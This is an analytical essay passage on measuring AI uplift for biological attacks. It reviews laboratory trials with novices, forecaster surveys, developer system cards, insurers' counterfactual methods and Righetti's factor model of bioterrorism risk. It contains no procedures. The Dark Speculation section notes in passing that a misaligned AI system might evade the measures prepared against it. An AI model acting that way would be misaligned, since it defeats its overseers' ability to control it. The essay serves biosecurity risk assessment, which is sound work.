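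Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer instead of the share of correct answers. If p₁ is the accuracy with AI and p₀ the accuracy without it, then

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

With AI, the novices' accuracy rose about 3.4-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. That is a big improvement, but they still got most of the work wrong. On two difficult sets of questions, the novices with AI outscored experts who had only the internet, by 41% to 31% and by 28% to 22%, though the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question.

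The exception was one set of problems on which the AI group scored slightly lower than the internet group, 53% against 58%. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the published paper that contained the key method, and they suggest that participants therefore had to read rather than search for information. If so, much of AI's advantage elsewhere came from helping people find information. This is only one comparison, and mistakes in the instructions and refusals by some models complicate it. But it resembles the claim that Endo failed despite having the relevant protocols. Someone who already has the right document may gain much less from AI than someone who has to look for it.

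The table puts these trials beside RAND's 2024 planning study, which tested models from the summer of 2023.

| Study and outcome | Participants | With AI | Internet only | Effect and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues: all three core laboratory tasks | 153 | 5.2% | 6.6% | Ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Hong and colleagues: growing cells | 153 | 68.8% | 55.3% | Ratio 1.25; P = 0.059 |
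| Romero-Severson and colleagues: routine laboratory task, first attempt | 10 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | Ratio 3; far too few people |
| Zhang and colleagues: computer-based problems | 57 | About 17% | About 5% | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| RAND: written attack plans | 12 teams | 8 teams | 4 teams | No significant difference |

The written studies differ too much to show a trend on their own, but RAND's result contrasts with the gains found with 2025 models, so a weak result for one generation of models may not hold for the next. Laboratory results could change in the same way.

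### Why written gains may not reach the bench

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares the 2026 results and suggests that AI's benefit may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Part of the explanation is that the two kinds of test define success differently. A participant in a written test can hand in the model's answer, but someone in a laboratory has to carry out the advice, notice whether it worked and decide what to do next, and failing any one task means failing the whole sequence. If AI raised success at growing cells by a quarter and changed nothing else, five completions would become about six, a difference that a trial of this size could not detect.

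Test questions also give models unusually good material to work with, because experts write them in technical language and include the details that matter. Hong and colleagues point out that a novice may omit those details, fail to recognise a wrong answer and not know what to ask next. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* warns that tests based on images chosen for scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images that scientists deal with every day.

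Participants also left much of the models' ability unused. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and those who used AI more were not clearly better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows physical movements more clearly than text. Zhang and colleagues found a gap even in work done at a computer. On one molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49%, while novices using AI scored 25%.

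Sometimes the advice itself was wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues examined a step in the DNA task that required choosing materials from a supplied list, which takes analysis but no manual skill. In the original results, 56 members of the AI group counted as having chosen correctly because their requests included the right materials, but many had also requested others. Notebooks showed that only 33 people had used the right materials in their last attempt, and four of those had used an unsuitable method. Of the remaining 29, 12 completed the task.

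This changes the estimate of how hard the manual work was. The success rate rises from 21% (12 of 56 people) to 41% when only the 29 who chose correctly are counted. Those 29 may have been more capable in the laboratory, so 41% could be too high for the whole group. Even so, more than half of those who requested materials made a mistake before manual skill could affect the outcome.

People in the trial were held back partly by missing information, even when they had both a chatbot and the internet, because they needed correct information and the ability to recognise it. So a sceptic can't use the trial as proof that they lacked only hands-on skill. The result supports the view that knowledge matters, but weakens the assumption that a 2025 chatbot would have supplied it.

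Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. They expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift. This prediction is also a counterfactual about a past event, but it rests on the trial's transcripts and notebooks. Nobody has such records for Aum Shinrikyo. Researchers can also test the prediction by repeating the trial.

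### Do the principles behind the rewrites predict the results?

The test of projectability is whether the same reasoning holds elsewhere. If a chatbot could have supplied what past attackers lacked, volunteers with a chatbot should do better than those with only the internet. They did much better on computer-based problems. They also made somewhat more progress in the laboratory, but the trials do not show that they were more likely to complete the whole sequence of steps.

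Experts had expected a much clearer result. Before the Active Site trial was published, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict its results. They reported the predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median prediction was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks.

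| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters, median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because specialists forget how hard their work is for beginners. The groups were small, though, and the differences between them are uncertain. Yet the virologists expected a smaller proportional gain from AI than the superforecasters did. Someone can therefore misjudge how difficult a task is without greatly misjudging how much AI helps with it. A rewrite depends on both judgements, and published rewrites seldom separate them.

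The trial is a reason to trust less in the belief that models that answer expert questions very well will greatly help novices. That belief was reasonable before the trial, and the forecasts show that many informed people held some version of it. The trial does not refute it, because the confidence interval still includes the doubling that the forecasters expected.

Sandbrink's narrower principle, that a chatbot can raise a point the user did not know to ask about, has mixed support. Zhang and colleagues used AI to classify participants' written answers and estimated that access to a model raised the correction rate for major errors by 37 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 6 to 67, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. In the laboratory, the models sometimes introduced errors that novices failed to catch. A chatbot might therefore have corrected Endo's supposed misunderstanding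 or introduced a new one.

The faster progress in growing cells fits Sandbrink's other suggestion, that AI could help through tailored instructions and troubleshooting. Such a speed-up would matter most to a group short of time, as al-Qaeda was in Harmouch's account of its anthrax programme. But Hong and colleagues found no significant time savings on the other tasks.

The sceptics' principle has not done much better. More than half of the novices with only the internet managed to grow cells, far more than expected if basic laboratory skills were as hard to learn without a teacher as some sceptics suggest. Hong and colleagues say this challenges the assumption that such work is difficult without a mentor. It also fits Jia and colleagues' view that people can learn simple manual techniques in days with supervision and weeks without it. The low completion rate for the whole sequence fits the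 sceptics' view better, although Rodriguez and colleagues have shown that a lack of manual skill was not the only reason for it.

A repeat of the trial would test both principles again. Forecasters who answered a second survey after learning the 2025 results gave a median prediction that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% in 2030. If newer models raised the rate to 25%, the case that better advice can overcome a lack of expertise would be much stronger. If the rate stayed near 5% even though the advice was now correct, the sceptics would have the better explanation.

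### From volunteers to attackers

Even a perfect repeat of the trial would not recreate a secret weapons programme. The volunteers received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing, had no reason to hide and worked in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped. Hong and colleagues deliberately left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, both of which a real group has to do. The trial therefore provides no evidence on whether AI would help with those tasks a great deal or hardly at all.

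Attackers may also be far more persistent than the trial's volunteers. Aum Shinrikyo worked on biological weapons for years, while the volunteers had eight weeks and could not study the subject at home. More time would probably raise the success rates of both trial groups, but its effect on uplift is hard to predict. The AI group might turn early progress into completed tasks, or the internet group might catch up.

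Measured uplift also depends on the baseline. Active Site prevented participants from asking anyone for help, even on online forums. That was necessary for a clean comparison, but a real group may include a trained scientist or know someone who can answer questions. A chatbot might add less for such a group than for an isolated novice.

Experts might also make better use of AI. According to Transformer, tests that Google and Anthropic ran for models released by early 2026 found that AI generally sped up experts' research but confused novices. Endo had studied virology and Iraq's programme employed trained staff, so trials with novices are a poor guide to how either would have used AI. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with trained biologists. Trained biologists would be harder to recruit, and measuring success in original research is harder than checking whether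 someone has completed a known procedure.

These trials also don't test organisations. A participant who received good advice could follow it without having to persuade a leader like Asahara or a frightened manager in Iraq. Results for individuals may therefore overstate the benefit to a badly run group, which might not be able to use the advice, or understate the benefit to a well-run team.

Some of these differences would make the effect larger for attackers and others would make it smaller, so the measured effect can't be treated as a minimum or a maximum for them. One of the trial's authors, writing for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), says that trials may understate what people can eventually achieve, because users need time to learn how to use models and others need time to build tools around them. The author adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate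 real-world effects.

### What developers now report

No larger randomised laboratory trial with newer models seems to have appeared by December 2026. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four leading models came out while it ran. The author recommends a new trial about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model.

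The gap between the models in the trial and current ones is already large. The newest model participants could use, Claude Opus 4.1, became available four days before the trial ended. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest model took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Mathematical ability doesn't measure usefulness in a laboratory, but a model that can do this is a very different source of help from those of mid-2025.

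Companies have changed their assessments accordingly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 limited its warning about people with basic technical training to known weapons. Anthropic did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones, and it reached the same conclusion three weeks later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. A company may reasonably make such judgements about risk before the evidence is conclusive, but they do not measure how much more often novices succeed.

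OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a test in which the model carried out weeks of harmless laboratory work in a simulation, operating the instruments and recovering from mistakes without further guidance. With such a model, a novice would not need manual laboratory skill, but would need access to the advanced facility that the simulation assumed. OpenAI says it has no "indicative threshold" yet for how much uplift in this test would be concerning.

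Anthropic's comparison for Claude Mythos 5.2 had no results for work done without the model, so it asked people to estimate them. Mowshowitz quotes the estimates from the model's system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In two scenarios, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without it. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

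The Active Site trial gives some reason for caution about these counterfactual estimates. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people in the AI group became less convinced that it was helping. The internet group knew their tasks, laboratory and difficulties far better than any historian knows Aum Shinrikyo's, yet they seem to have expected more from AI than its users were getting. Anthropic's participants had at least used the model, and they may well be right about a deadline as short as 16 hours. A control group with the same deadline and no model would show whether they are right.

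## Can a past incident yield a number for uplift?

To give a probability of success, a rewrite would have to account for every obstacle the attackers faced. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters.

Suppose that an attack succeeds only if a group gets past four barriers, and that groups of this kind get past each barrier one time in five. Suppose also that the barriers are independent, so that getting past one does not change the odds at the next. The chance of success is then

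$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.0016$$

or 0.16%. Now let AI raise the odds at some of the barriers from one in five to four in five.

| Barriers that AI eases | Chance of success | Successes in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16% | 16 |
| One | 0.64% | 64 |
| Two | 2.6% | 256 |
| Three | 10% | 1,024 |
| All four | 41% | 4,096 |

Without AI, 9,984 of the 10,000 attempts fail. Easing one barrier would make 48 of these succeed, or about one in 200. A writer who finds one cause of a failed attack and imagines AI removing it should therefore expect the attack to fail anyway. But easing all four barriers would make about two in five of the failed attempts succeed, because easing each barrier multiplies the chance of success by four, and easing all of them multiplies it by 256.

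Sceptics therefore have a strong case when a rewrite has a chatbot supply a single missing fact, but a weaker one when the AI system could help with planning, calculation and troubleshooting at the same time.

The same help can also matter far more to one group than to another, so a ratio alone is a poor measure of danger. A group that already gets past each of three barriers four times in five has a 10% chance of success, and easing the last barrier raises it to 41%. Both this group and the weaker one become four times as likely to succeed, but this group gains 31 percentage points and the weaker one gains about half a point.

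Real barriers are seldom independent. Suppose one group in five is competent enough to pass all four barriers and the others pass none. Each barrier still stops four groups in five, but 20% of groups now succeed instead of 0.16%. The failing groups would all succeed if they became competent, but easing a single barrier would help none of them. *Reimagining history* (Lloyd's, 2017), which the London insurance market produced with the modelling company RMS, describes how eight defensive barriers failed in the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster of 2010, partly because human error had made them less independent. Aum Shinrikyo's overdetermined failure may also have had a shared cause, so multiplying the separate odds of overcoming each problem could underestimate its chances of success.

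### How insurers rewrite disasters

Insurers have reason to rewrite past events because major disasters are rare, and a company that looks only at actual losses may mistake good luck for safety. Woo (2017), in *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, suggests asking what change would have pushed a past event towards disaster and how likely that change was. Lloyd's calls a worse version of a past event a downward counterfactual and a better version an upward one. People think of upward counterfactuals much more often, usually after something has gone wrong.

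For each event, the analyst lists several alternative losses, C₁, C₂ and so on, with their probabilities, p₁, p₂ and so on. If the list covers every possible outcome, including the real one, the average loss is

$$\bar{C} = p_1C_1 + p_2C_2 + \dots$$

Woo applies the idea to a wildfire in the East Bay Hills of California in October 1991. Firefighters were bringing the fire under control by the first nightfall, but a new ignition the next morning and a hot, dry wind spread it faster than they could contain it. It destroyed more than 3,800 homes and killed 25 people. According to the official report, the crews could not have stopped the fire from spreading while the wind lasted. They contained it only when the wind changed.

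The rewrite changes only the wind, which blows for another half-day. The houses, vegetation and fire crews stay the same. More of the area downwind burns, and the insured loss far exceeds the actual $2.7 billion. An analyst can judge how likely this was from decades of Californian weather observations, which show how long such winds tend to last. Woo puts the chance at a few percent.

He gives no figure for the larger loss, but the remaining step is a simple multiplication. If the longer wind had a 3% chance and would have added $5 billion in losses (both figures are invented), it would add $150 million to the average loss.

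This is a good counterfactual by the historians' standards, because the change is small, nothing else has to change to make it possible, and the way wind affects fire damage is well understood. Its probability also comes from measured variation. The same is true of the storm surge that reached Boston at low tide in February 2013. Lloyd's puts the chance that it would have arrived at high tide at about one in six. Simulations can extend a short record. *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events*, a later paper by the same RMS analyst, cites climate simulations in which south-east England has a 7% chance each winter of breaking its monthly rainfall record.

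The numbers are much less reliable when the outcome depends on people. In December 1994, Algerian hijackers planned to crash an airliner into the Eiffel Tower, but an informant revealed the plan and French commandos stormed the plane. Woo writes that the chance of the informant failing was "at least 10%", but he cites no record of how often informants fail. *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* shows how an analyst could have arrived at the attacks of 11 September 2001 by imagining an earlier plane crash made worse in a few steps, but it gives no probability for any step.

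That paper proposes an exercise in which analysts sit around a table and take turns making a past loss about 10% worse until nobody can think of a plausible way to continue. It compares this to a Victorian parlour game, nearly the same words Carr used as an insult. The exercise still makes sense for an insurer who wants to find disasters that its models have missed, but it does not measure how likely those disasters are.

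### What could take the place of the wind?

Winds vary naturally, so an analyst can look up how often they last longer than they did in a given incident. No such record exists for AI in the 1990s, because no group had a chatbot. An analyst who assumes that a group had one still has to estimate the group's chance of success both with and without it.

Insurers' methods could help estimate the group's chance of success without AI. A failed attempt does not show that the group had no chance, just as the wind stopping when it did in 1991 does not show that it had to stop then. The group might have succeeded without AI if it had recruited a different scientist or the police had been slower. An estimate of that chance would replace the zero that makes the uplift ratio infinite for a single failure. The estimate would be rough, because nobody has records of secret weapons programmes comparable to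 decades of weather observations.

For the chance with AI, laboratory trials are the nearest thing to a weather record, though they cover only some of the barriers.

Insurers look for worse versions of past disasters to learn how much they might have to pay. An analyst who searched for AI's effects in the same way would leave out how bad advice can damage an attacker's plans, and so would overstate the average effect.

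### Using many cases instead of one

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the non-profit GovAI, Righetti (2025) estimates how often one kind of attack might happen in a year. He breaks the problem into factors and estimates each one from past cases, statistics and surveys, rather than rewriting any single incident.

Righetti considers only attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, that start an epidemic killing more than 10,000 people within three years. He explicitly excludes Aum Shinrikyo because more than five of its members worked on weapons. Its biological agents would not qualify either, since neither anthrax nor botulinum toxin causes epidemics. He chose lone actors partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves more room for AI to make a difference.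 His results therefore include no figure for the cult or for other ways AI might be misused.

He multiplies six factors:

$$\text{expected deaths per year} = A \times L \times O \times R \times E \times D$$

- **A, number of actors:** people with a given level of education and enough money.
- **L, laboratory success rate:** the share who could do the technical work in good conditions.
- **O, operational success rate:** the share of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside a proper laboratory, including the risk of detection.
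- **R, radicalisation rate:** the share who would try in a given year.
- **E, escalation probability:** the chance that a release becomes an epidemic.
- **D, potential damages:** the number of deaths if it does.

The first five factors together give the annual chance of such an epidemic. Righetti estimates the first four separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in STEM, and everyone else with enough money.

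He then imagines a future AI system that passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it raises the share of science graduates who can complete a demanding laboratory procedure by 10 percentage points. It also helps graduates to write attack plans that a panel of experts rates as satisfactory. These are the changes he makes:

| Group | Number of people | Laboratory success, today and with AI | Attempts per million people a year, today and with AI |
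|---|---|---|---|
| Biology doctorates | 150,000 | 20%, 40% | 0.3, 0.3 |
| Science graduates | 20 million | 1%, 11% | 0.03, 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1%, 1% | 0.01, 0.02 |

Righetti estimates that if developers added no new safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%. His 90% intervals are 0.02% to 1.4% today and 0.15% to 13% with AI. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These death figures are averages over many possible years, and in nearly all of those years nobody would die in such an attack.

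Both estimates depend on many of the same uncertain inputs, such as the chance that a release becomes an epidemic. If that chance is lower than assumed, both estimates fall. The overlap between their intervals therefore does not mean that AI might have no effect.

### What drives the increase

Attempt rates double for two of the three groups. Righetti reasons that more people may try if they know AI has greatly improved their chances. This effect is plausible, but no laboratory trial measures it. It also isn't uplift in the usual sense, because it doesn't make any one person more capable.

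The assumption that more people would try with AI accounts for nearly half of the estimated increase. Multiplying his rounded central values gives an annual chance of about 0.16% today and 1.1% with AI, close to the results of his simulations. If attempt rates stay as they are today, the figure with AI falls to about 0.7%.

The second test, on attack plans, changes none of the central values. Righetti leaves the operational success rate unchanged because he expects two effects to roughly cancel out. AI would help with the practical side of an attack. But the few graduates who could do the laboratory work today are unusually capable, and those who needed AI to do it would be more ordinary and so worse at everything else. This is a careful answer to a cotenability problem, because AI would change who reaches the later barriers, and an analyst can't assume that those people would do as well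 there as today's few.

In the model, as with the four invented barriers, the effect of one change depends on the other. Raising only the laboratory success rate of science graduates to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their attempt rate to one in a million leaves them below 33,000. Making both changes raises expected deaths above 100,000 a year.

Righetti assumes a gain of 10 percentage points in laboratory skill, rather than deriving it from history, and works out what would follow. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 did not find a gain that large, although it used different tasks and older models. His result is a conditional claim about a future system, and to apply it to a particular model, a reader still has to find out how much that model helps.

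### How past cases enter the model

Attackers who give up after a month are much less likely to succeed than those who keep going for a year. To estimate how long people persist, Righetti uses a colleague's judgments of how many months a set of bomb plots and biological crimes each took to plan. He also looks at studies of other terrorist plots and, as a rough check, at how long people keep up diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. He concludes that about 32% of people who put in a month's effort would continue for three months, and about 8% for a year. Aum Shinrikyo appears as an example in this part of the estimate, although the model excludes it.

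For the attempt rate, he takes people who sought other weapons and asks whether they would plausibly have tried to cause an epidemic if they had been able to. This is a counterfactual about past attackers, so the model still relies on rewriting past incidents. But the question is narrower than whether a group would have succeeded with AI, and it covers many cases, so a mistake about one of them affects the estimate less. From these cases he estimates about two such people in 30 years, which he converts to 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year. A comparison with plots to assassinate American presidents gives about 0.1, and he settles on 0.03.

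Estimates of other factors rely little on past attacks. The number of actors comes mainly from education and wealth statistics, and the number of deaths from the history of natural epidemics. The escalation probability draws heavily on private conversations with experts, and Righetti withholds some details because they are sensitive.

The report is also inconsistent in places. Its summary gives an operational success rate of 33% for science graduates, while later tables give 26%. The tables also label this row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the figures are for those who would succeed. Neither problem changes the overall result much, but a reader who took the label literally would misunderstand the model.

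### What the reviewers thought

Six subject experts and five superforecasters made their own estimates with the same model. Their median estimate of the annual chance rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, close to Righetti's result. Individual answers differed widely, and some people's 90% ranges did not overlap.

This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the reviewers read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before they answered. He acknowledges that giving them more information risked anchoring them to his views. The 46 experts and 22 superforecasters in an earlier survey he used had not seen his figures, and their estimates of laboratory success differed by several orders of magnitude.

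The experts also expected AI to make less difference than he did. Their median estimate of the annual chance tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, while his rose sevenfold. Their estimate of expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. So people can roughly agree on the risk with AI and still disagree on how much of it AI has added.

### Separating the story from the estimate

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to put numbers on disasters that have not happened. It builds on an exercise in which the US government gives insurers a detailed description of an imaginary terrorist attack and asks what they would have to pay. The proposal is to add an estimate of probability and repeat the process regularly.

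An agency would write a detailed scenario of an AI-related catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, would estimate how often it might happen and how much damage it would do. The agency would combine these figures with evidence from real events, publish the result and write another scenario. If λ is the expected number of such events a year and ξ the average loss from each, the scenario adds

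$$\lambda \times \xi$$

to the expected annual loss.

Separating the writers from the underwriters matters because the writers have a reason to make a scenario vivid, while the underwriters are free to call it very unlikely. In published rewrites of past attacks, the same person usually writes the scenario and judges how plausible it is. Separate underwriters would have no stake in the scenario, although a detailed one could still sway them.

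Carpenter and colleagues argue mathematically that an analyst who ignores imagined events will underestimate the total risk. If such an analyst would notice an imagined risk only with probability π, the expected shortfall is

$$(1 - \pi) \times \lambda \times \xi$$

This holds if the underwriters' figures for λ and ξ are right on average. Carpenter and colleagues admit that, without a real catastrophe to compare with, "there is no reality check". When they add errors to the loss estimates, they assume the errors average zero. The experiments on detailed scenarios suggest that most errors would be overestimates, and repeating the exercise would not remove them. The paper does show that overly anxious underwriters could wrongly persuade a regulator to block a technology.

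It also names other limits. The model treats catastrophes as independent, but one attack may inspire others, or damage to one system may spread to the next. Writers may keep producing familiar or dramatic scenarios. Malicious people might learn from what the agency publishes, and a misaligned AI system might avoid the actions people have prepared for. Carpenter and colleagues present no trial of the procedure, though they say trying it would be the best way to learn whether it is useful.

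Even if the procedure works, it estimates risk, not uplift. To estimate uplift, the underwriters would have to price each scenario twice, once for attackers with AI and once for the same attackers without it. Comparing the two prices would also show whether AI was what made the scenario frightening.

### Objections to putting numbers on terrorism

There have been few biological attacks, so any model of them is hard to check. Righetti cites a warning from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, that checking predictions of such rare events against the past reveals little about how accurate the predictions are.

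Even a long record can give a poor estimate of risk. Lloyd's simulated 110 years of hurricanes 1,000 times, using the same underlying risk each time. In the middle 95% of these histories, the average annual loss ranged from 69% to 142% of its true value. The number of strongest-category hurricanes that made landfall ranged from 1 to 10, with an average of 4.4. The analysts knew the true risk because they had chosen it, but nobody knows the true risk of terrorism or has a 110-year record of comparable attacks.

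Analysts usually draw on evidence from related events. Righetti uses a database of 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263 (45%) succeeded. Among individuals who sought biological agents, 10 of 48 (21%) succeeded. The smaller set is more relevant, but its success rate is more affected by chance, and it probably omits undiscovered failures. He also considers plots against American presidents, where 2 of 32 at least injured the target, and large heists, where 18 of 23 succeeded. These comparisons give success rates from 6% to 78%. They rule out some extreme answers, but analysts still have to decide which comparison deserves the most weight.

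Another objection is that attackers, unlike natural hazards, adapt. A terrorist who expects one method to fail may choose another, so past rates reflect the defences and opportunities of their time. Analysts can account for this by letting a model's factors affect one another, as Righetti does in a simple way when he raises the attempt rate. He also warns that terrorism comes in waves and that publicity about a weapon might inspire imitators. These adjustments make a model more realistic, but the size of each is a guess, and analysts have to revise it when attackers or defenders change their behaviour.

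Critics also object that the inputs are subjective. Righetti himself notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached very different conclusions. Multiplying such judgements can make them look more exact than they are, especially if readers remember the central estimate and forget the interval.

The best reply is that a verbal claim depends on the same judgements without stating them. If one person says that AI would make an attack "much more likely" and another disagrees, nobody can tell whether they differ about skill, motivation or the chance of arrest. Bunn and Mueller can at least find the inputs they disagree on. This is a good reason to use a model in an argument, but a weaker reason to believe its answer, because nobody can yet check whether forecasters are accurate about attacks that have almost never happened.

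### Where each number comes from

Righetti rates how much evidence exists for each of his factors. The table shows those ratings alongside what the historical record and his own judgement contribute.

| Factor | Evidence | What records contribute | What judgement adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | High | Counts of graduates; data on wealth | Which people have relevant skills |
| Laboratory success | Low | How long past plotters persisted | How often they would succeed; how much AI would help |
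| Operational success | Medium | Success rates of other plots and crimes | Which comparison fits; how capable the remaining people are |
| Attempt rate | Low | Cases of people who sought similar weapons | Whether they would have wanted an epidemic; whether AI would encourage more attempts |
| Escalation | Low | Very little | Nearly all of the estimate |
| Deaths | High | The severity of natural epidemics | Whether a deliberate epidemic would be similar |

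The factors with the most evidence matter least to the size of the uplift. Within one group of people, the number of actors, the escalation probability and the number of deaths are the same with AI and without it, so they cancel out when one result is divided by the other:

$$\frac{\text{risk with AI}}{\text{risk without AI}} = \frac{L_{\text{AI}}}{L} \times \frac{O_{\text{AI}}}{O} \times \frac{R_{\text{AI}}}{R}$$

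Righetti's central values give a 22-fold increase in risk from science graduates (11 × 1 × 2), but only a twofold increase from people with biology doctorates. The overall increase is about sevenfold because people with doctorates account for most of the risk today. History helps to estimate today's risk, but the 11 follows from a trial result that Righetti assumed, and the 2 is his guess about how many more people would try.
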